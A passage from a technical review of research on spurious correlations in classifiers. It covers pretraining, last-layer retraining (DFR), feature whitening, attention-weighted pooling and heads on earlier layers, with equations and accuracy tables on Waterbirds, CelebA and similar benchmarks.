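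Results on natural shifts were similar but less consistent. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a classifier to divide shifted ImageNet datasets into images that resembled the training data and images that did not. On sketches and artistic renditions, pretraining helped more with the unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-V2 it helped little with either group, and the best of 55 pretrained models gained only 1.8 points. They suggest that ImageNet-V2 may contain harder examples, so extrapolation may not be the main difficulty even when images look unfamiliar.

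The distinction between the two failures is also less clear when counterexamples are rare. In work on language models, Tu and colleagues argue that pretraining can help against spurious correlations by letting a model generalise better from the few examples that contradict them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite this work and regard the effect as another form of extrapolation. Pretraining may thus help a model learn more from a small minority group, but only if the training data include some of those examples.

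If pretraining supplies the ability to extrapolate, the fine-tuning dataset can be small as long as it is free of the misleading correlation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on hair colour in CelebA. They edited portraits of women to change only the hair colour and used both versions, so that age, hairstyle and other attributes no longer predicted the label. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on 64 such images gave greater effective robustness than fine-tuning it on the whole of CelebA. Models trained from scratch on these images were also robust, but needed many more of them to reach comparable accuracy. The pretrained models generalised better from women to men, who did not appear in the edited set.

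## What refitting the last layer shows about the features

When a network fails on cows standing on sand, its features may not encode the animal's shape, or the last layer may give that information too little weight. Retraining only the last layer helps distinguish these cases because it leaves the features unchanged.

### The procedure

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed the best-known version in 2022 and called it Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It has four steps:

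1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training set.
2. Freeze the extractor and discard the head.
3. Take held-out examples with known groups, and draw the same number from each group.
4. Fit a new linear head to the frozen features of these examples by logistic regression.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* describes the last two steps in detail. It draws ten balanced samples, fits a head to each and averages the ten heads. It penalises the squares of the weights, whereas the original method penalises their absolute values. It chooses the strength of the penalty by worst-group accuracy on examples not used to fit the trial heads. Averaging is a sensible precaution because the smallest group in the paper's Waterbirds validation set has 13 photographs. A balanced sample therefore contains at most 52 different photographs, and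 ResNet50 produces 2,048 features for each.

The data used to fit the head can greatly affect worst-group accuracy. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) compares heads fitted to the same frozen Waterbirds features. Worst-group accuracy was 79.4% with the original training data and 93.9% with validation data, in which the groups are better balanced.

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) reports that DFR raised average accuracy on CelebA's minority groups from 90.8% to 96.2%. Chew and Wang trained a ResNet18 from random weights, then fitted a new last layer on 1,000 balanced images. The ERM network they compared it with had those images in its training set, so extra data does not explain the gain. These averages should not be compared with worst-group accuracies.

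### What a refitted head can establish

If the new head does well on every group, the features contain enough information for a linear head to predict the label. They may still encode the background, since a head fitted on balanced data can give it no weight. Good results also do not show that ERM on this dataset produced the core features, because many of these networks start from ImageNet pretraining. In the Freeze then Train experiments, the pretrained features sometimes did better than the features ERM had adapted.

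A successful refit also doesn't prove that the old head was badly fitted. With the blurred photographs, a head refitted on balanced groups would classify by the shape instead of the background. Worst-group accuracy would rise from 0% to 80%, even though the old head was the best possible one for the distribution it was fitted on.

A failed refit is harder to interpret, because it shows only that this kind of head could not recover the information with this amount of data, not that the information is absent. The earlier extractor that returns the background and its product with the shape loses no information about the shape. But in balanced data neither number is correlated with the label, so the least-squares head gives both a weight of zero. A new head can also fail because it has too few examples.

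### Does refitting work without balanced data?

LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that refitting the head improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data had the same group imbalance as the training set. This was surprising because the old and new heads were trained on data with the same correlation. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tested two explanations in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025).

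Their initial hypothesis combined neural collapse with the maximum-margin result. During ERM, the features of each class might collapse to a mean dominated by majority examples, which would bias the head. Held-out features would not have collapsed, so a new head trained on them could approach a maximum-margin classifier that treats the groups more evenly.

Experiments by Hill and colleagues did not support either part of this explanation. They tracked the within-class measure of collapse on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, CivilComments (toxic comments) and MultiNLI (natural language inference). An exact calculation for the image networks would have needed about 150 GiB of memory, so they estimated the measure from random vectors, which took about 2 MiB. The measure did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and its values on training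 and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

The refitted heads were also still some way from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data was a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.28 on Waterbirds, 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments.

The other explanation was that the held-out data had been better balanced after all. Hill and colleagues removed examples to vary the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the network's training set and in the held-out set used to refit the head. They kept the amount of data in each stage constant and compared each refitted network with an ERM network trained on both sets together. Refitting gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and did harm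 when the held-out set was less balanced.

Worst-group accuracy after refitting was close to that of a whole network trained at the same ratio as the new head. The correlation between the two averaged more than 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but ranged from 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA. Where the match is close, features learned with few minority examples seem to work about as well with a balanced head as features learned with many.

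At the datasets' natural ratios, and with no correction for unequal classes, refitting brought no clear improvement on any of the four. Hill and colleagues trace the earlier reports of success to several kinds of hidden balancing:

- On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues had fitted the head on part of the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set.
- On CelebA and CivilComments, they had compared refitting with ERM networks that sampled rare classes more often, a practice that can damage ERM on these datasets. Refitting therefore had more room to improve.
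- Automatic Feature Reweighting, a related method, weights each held-out example by exp(−γp̂), where p̂ is the old model's confidence in the correct label, and also corrects for class size. At γ = 4, an example with p̂ = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p̂ = 0.9, which favours minority examples without using group labels.

Refitting the head also helps show whether a training choice, such as how to balance classes, has damaged the features. ERM did very poorly on CelebA when the rare class was given more weight in the loss. Refitting the head with balanced classes restored worst-group accuracy to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM network, so the weighting had done little lasting harm to the features.

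Equal group sizes do not always give the best worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, it fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best mixture for that dataset over-represented the majority groups.

Uselis and Oh's results seem to conflict with this account. On three datasets, they found that a head refitted on the original training data had higher worst-group accuracy than the network's own head. They don't explain this result. However, they chose the new head's settings using validation data from a shifted distribution, so the choice may have reflected some information about the minority groups.

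### Whitening the features before fitting the head

DFR needs group labels, at least for the held-out data. Whitening needs none, and it changes only the scale and orientation of the features. Suppose the features x have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the principal directions, and the diagonal entries λₖ of Λ are the variances along them. The whitened features are

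z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ x.

The transformation rotates the features onto their principal directions and divides each one by its standard deviation. A head with weights w on the original features gives the same outputs as a head with weights v = Λ^(1/2)Uᵀw on the whitened ones. In terms of v, the quantity that the maximum-margin classifier minimises is

‖w‖² = Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ.

Dividing by λₖ produces the preference for high-variance directions described earlier. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights has the same bias. Fitting the head on whitened features replaces this sum with Σₖ vₖ², which weights all directions equally.

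This new quantity is proportional to the average squared output on the training data. The whitened maximum-margin classifier therefore minimises that average while keeping every output at least 1 on the correct side. A head that relies on the background tends to give majority examples larger outputs than minority ones, which raises the average. A perfectly predictive core feature can give every example an output of exactly 1 on the correct side.

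The paper proves a limit for a simulated task with one core feature, one spurious feature and more noise features than examples. The core and spurious features each have noise of variance σ² relative to their signal, and the spurious feature agrees with the label with probability p. Let ρ = 2p − 1 and ζ = 1 + σ². As the numbers of examples and noise features grow in proportion, the contributions of the two features to the output approach

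core: (ζ − ρ²)/(ζ² − ρ²) and spurious: ρσ²/(ζ² − ρ²).

After whitening, the contributions no longer depend on the scale of the spurious feature. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, they are 0.97 and 0.02. A least-squares head would find the same contributions with unlimited data and only these two features. Whitening therefore brings the head closer to the true risk minimiser among linear heads, but it doesn't remove the spurious feature's direct influence. With σ = 1, the core feature is much less reliable, and the contributions become 0.40 and 0.24.

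Whitening can fail when there are too few examples to estimate the covariance. In the 90/10 example with the small core feature, the maximum-margin classifier gives every training point an output of exactly 1, the smallest allowed. Whitening all directions with the sample covariance therefore returns the same classifier. Whitening only the two shared features would change the core contribution from 0.27 to 0.99 and the spurious one from 0.58 to 0, but that requires knowing which directions are noise.

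In the paper's simulations, whitening with the sample covariance worked worst when there were about as many noise features as examples, because it greatly enlarged some directions of very low variance. The researchers therefore adjust the estimated variances before dividing by them.

On real data, they fitted heads to features from fine-tuned networks, giving the classes equal weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 13.5 percentage points higher with whitening than with no preprocessing, and 23.6 points higher than with standardisation, which scales each coordinate separately and ignores correlations between them. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Adding whitening to DFR improved the result on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other two datasets.

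The Waterbirds gain is good evidence that the problem lay in the head. Whitening adds no information to the features, and any linear head on whitened features has an equivalent on the original ones. Better heads were therefore available on the original features, but the fitting procedure produced a worse one. However, whitening relies on the spurious feature having high variance. The researchers suggest that this may not be true on MultiNLI, where the spurious feature is the presence of negation words, and that some of these words may be needed to judge how the sentences relate.

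### Information lost in average pooling

In some networks, part of the problem arises just before the head. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces feature maps, each a grid of activations for different parts of the image. Global average pooling reduces each grid to its mean, and the head receives these means as its features.

Suppose a feature map has two locations, one with activation s from the animal and the other with activation b from the background. The pooled feature is (s + b)/2, which is 1 for a cow on grass and −1 for a camel on sand. It is 0 for both minority groups, so no head can separate those two groups using this feature alone. A weighted average that gives all its weight to the animal's location would return s.

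Chew and Wang studied this in the digit and photograph pairs described earlier, where the digit is the shortcut. They measured reliance by replacing one half of an image with the corresponding half of another image. If f is the model's output, the effect of the core half is

E_core(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x with another photograph)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute changes. E_spu is the corresponding effect of replacing the digit. The Core Effect Percentage is the average of

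E_core / (E_core + E_spu) × 100%.

A score near 100% means the output depends almost entirely on the photograph, and a score near 0% almost entirely on the digit. The measure also applies to single features and to single locations in a feature map. In the ERM network, whole feature maps scored around 50%, but individual locations often scored close to 0% or 100%. Information about the photograph and the digit was thus in separate locations until pooling averaged them.

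Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR) replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A small attention module computes the weights from each image's feature maps, so the weights can change with the core feature's position. DAR trains only this module and the head, on the same kind of balanced data as DFR.

| Model | Core Effect Percentage of the prediction |
|---|---|
| ERM, digit unrelated to the label in training | 95.6% |
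| ERM, digit correlated with the label | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with an extra layer before the head | 83.0% |
| DFR that also retrains the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| DAR | 95.2% |
| DAR trained to predict the digit | 6.1% |

DFR, which fits only a new head, closed less than half of the gap between the two ERM networks, while DAR closed almost all of it. DAR kept the convolutional layers frozen, so their feature maps must have contained core information that DFR did not use. Extra capacity doesn't seem to explain the difference, because retraining the last convolutional layer adjusts more weights than DAR but was less effective.

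A linear head can still recover the core information when each feature is mixed. If one pooled feature is (s + b)/2 and another is (s − b)/2, their sum is s. The network in this experiment has 512 features, many of which could mix the two sources in different proportions. Chew and Wang show that individual features are mixed, but they do not show how much information the whole set has lost. With only 1,000 balanced images, DFR may also have had too little data to find the right combination.

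The differences in accuracy are smaller than one might expect from the scores. The next table gives average accuracy on minority groups for networks trained from random weights.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and photograph pairs | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Spawrious (generated pictures of dogs) | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
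| SpuCo Animals (four classes, varied backgrounds) | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| UrbanCars (two shortcuts at once) | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

On all six datasets, moving from ERM to DFR improved performance more than moving from DFR to DAR. Most of the recoverable error in these comparisons therefore came from the head, and a smaller part came from pooling. DAR was no better than DFR when the core and spurious features occupied the same place, as in coloured digits.

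Some training choices improve the features. On SpuCo Animals, Chew and Wang trained the extractor with spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs. Both DFR and DAR then performed better, although each fitted its new parts in the same way as before.

### Heads on earlier layers

If late processing mixes or discards core information, a head placed on an earlier layer might do better. Uselis and Oh tested this on nine datasets with frozen, publicly available networks. They fitted a linear head to every layer, chose the best earlier layer using shifted validation data, and compared its head with one refitted on the final features.

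In one experiment, the heads themselves saw only data from the original training distribution. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Head on final features | Head on the best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA (CelebA with several shortcuts) | 20.8% | 46.0% |

When the heads were also trained on the full set of shifted validation data, the gap on Waterbirds nearly vanished, with 93.9% for the final features and 94.0% for the layer before them. The final features on Waterbirds therefore contained the core information in a form that a linear head could use, but a head fitted on the training distribution did not fully use it. On MultiCelebA, the earlier layer kept an advantage of 6.3 points, which suggests that the final features there were less useful to a linear head.

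Earlier layers helped more when shifted data was scarce. With at most 3% of it, their advantage was 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. The benefit also depended on the architecture. CIFAR-10C contains CIFAR-10 images with added noise and other distortions. With all of the shifted data, the best earlier layer was 6.3 points ahead on this set for a ResNet, but only 1.3 points ahead for a vision transformer. On CIFAR-100C, a similar set with 100 classes, the transformer's earlier layers were 0.2 points worse.

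By the data processing inequality, an earlier layer contains at least as much information about the label as a later one computed from it. Later layers are useful because they can make that information easier for a linear head to use. The results suggest that the last stages of a network do this for the training distribution, sometimes worsening performance on minority groups.

Uselis and Oh looked for the cause by comparing training and test images of the same group g. For each layer, they computed

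sensitivity = |1 − dist(train_g, test_g)/dist(train_g, train_g)|,

where dist is the mean squared distance between the features of two sets of images. The score is zero if test images lie as far from the training images as the training images lie from one another. For minority groups in CelebA and MultiCelebA, it was much higher in the final features than in earlier layers, whereas majority groups generally had lower scores.

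We would expect this pattern if the last stages had memorised the minority training images, an explanation that Uselis and Oh also suggest. Hill and colleagues found no neural collapse in their experiments, but this does not rule out memorisation, because their measure pools all the examples in a class and a difference confined to a small group would barely affect it. Neither study tested memorisation directly.

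The practical difficulty is choosing the layer. In a ResNet counted as eight layers, the seventh did well on Waterbirds and the fifth on CelebA. Uselis and Oh needed shifted validation data to choose the layer, even when they fitted the heads without shifted data.
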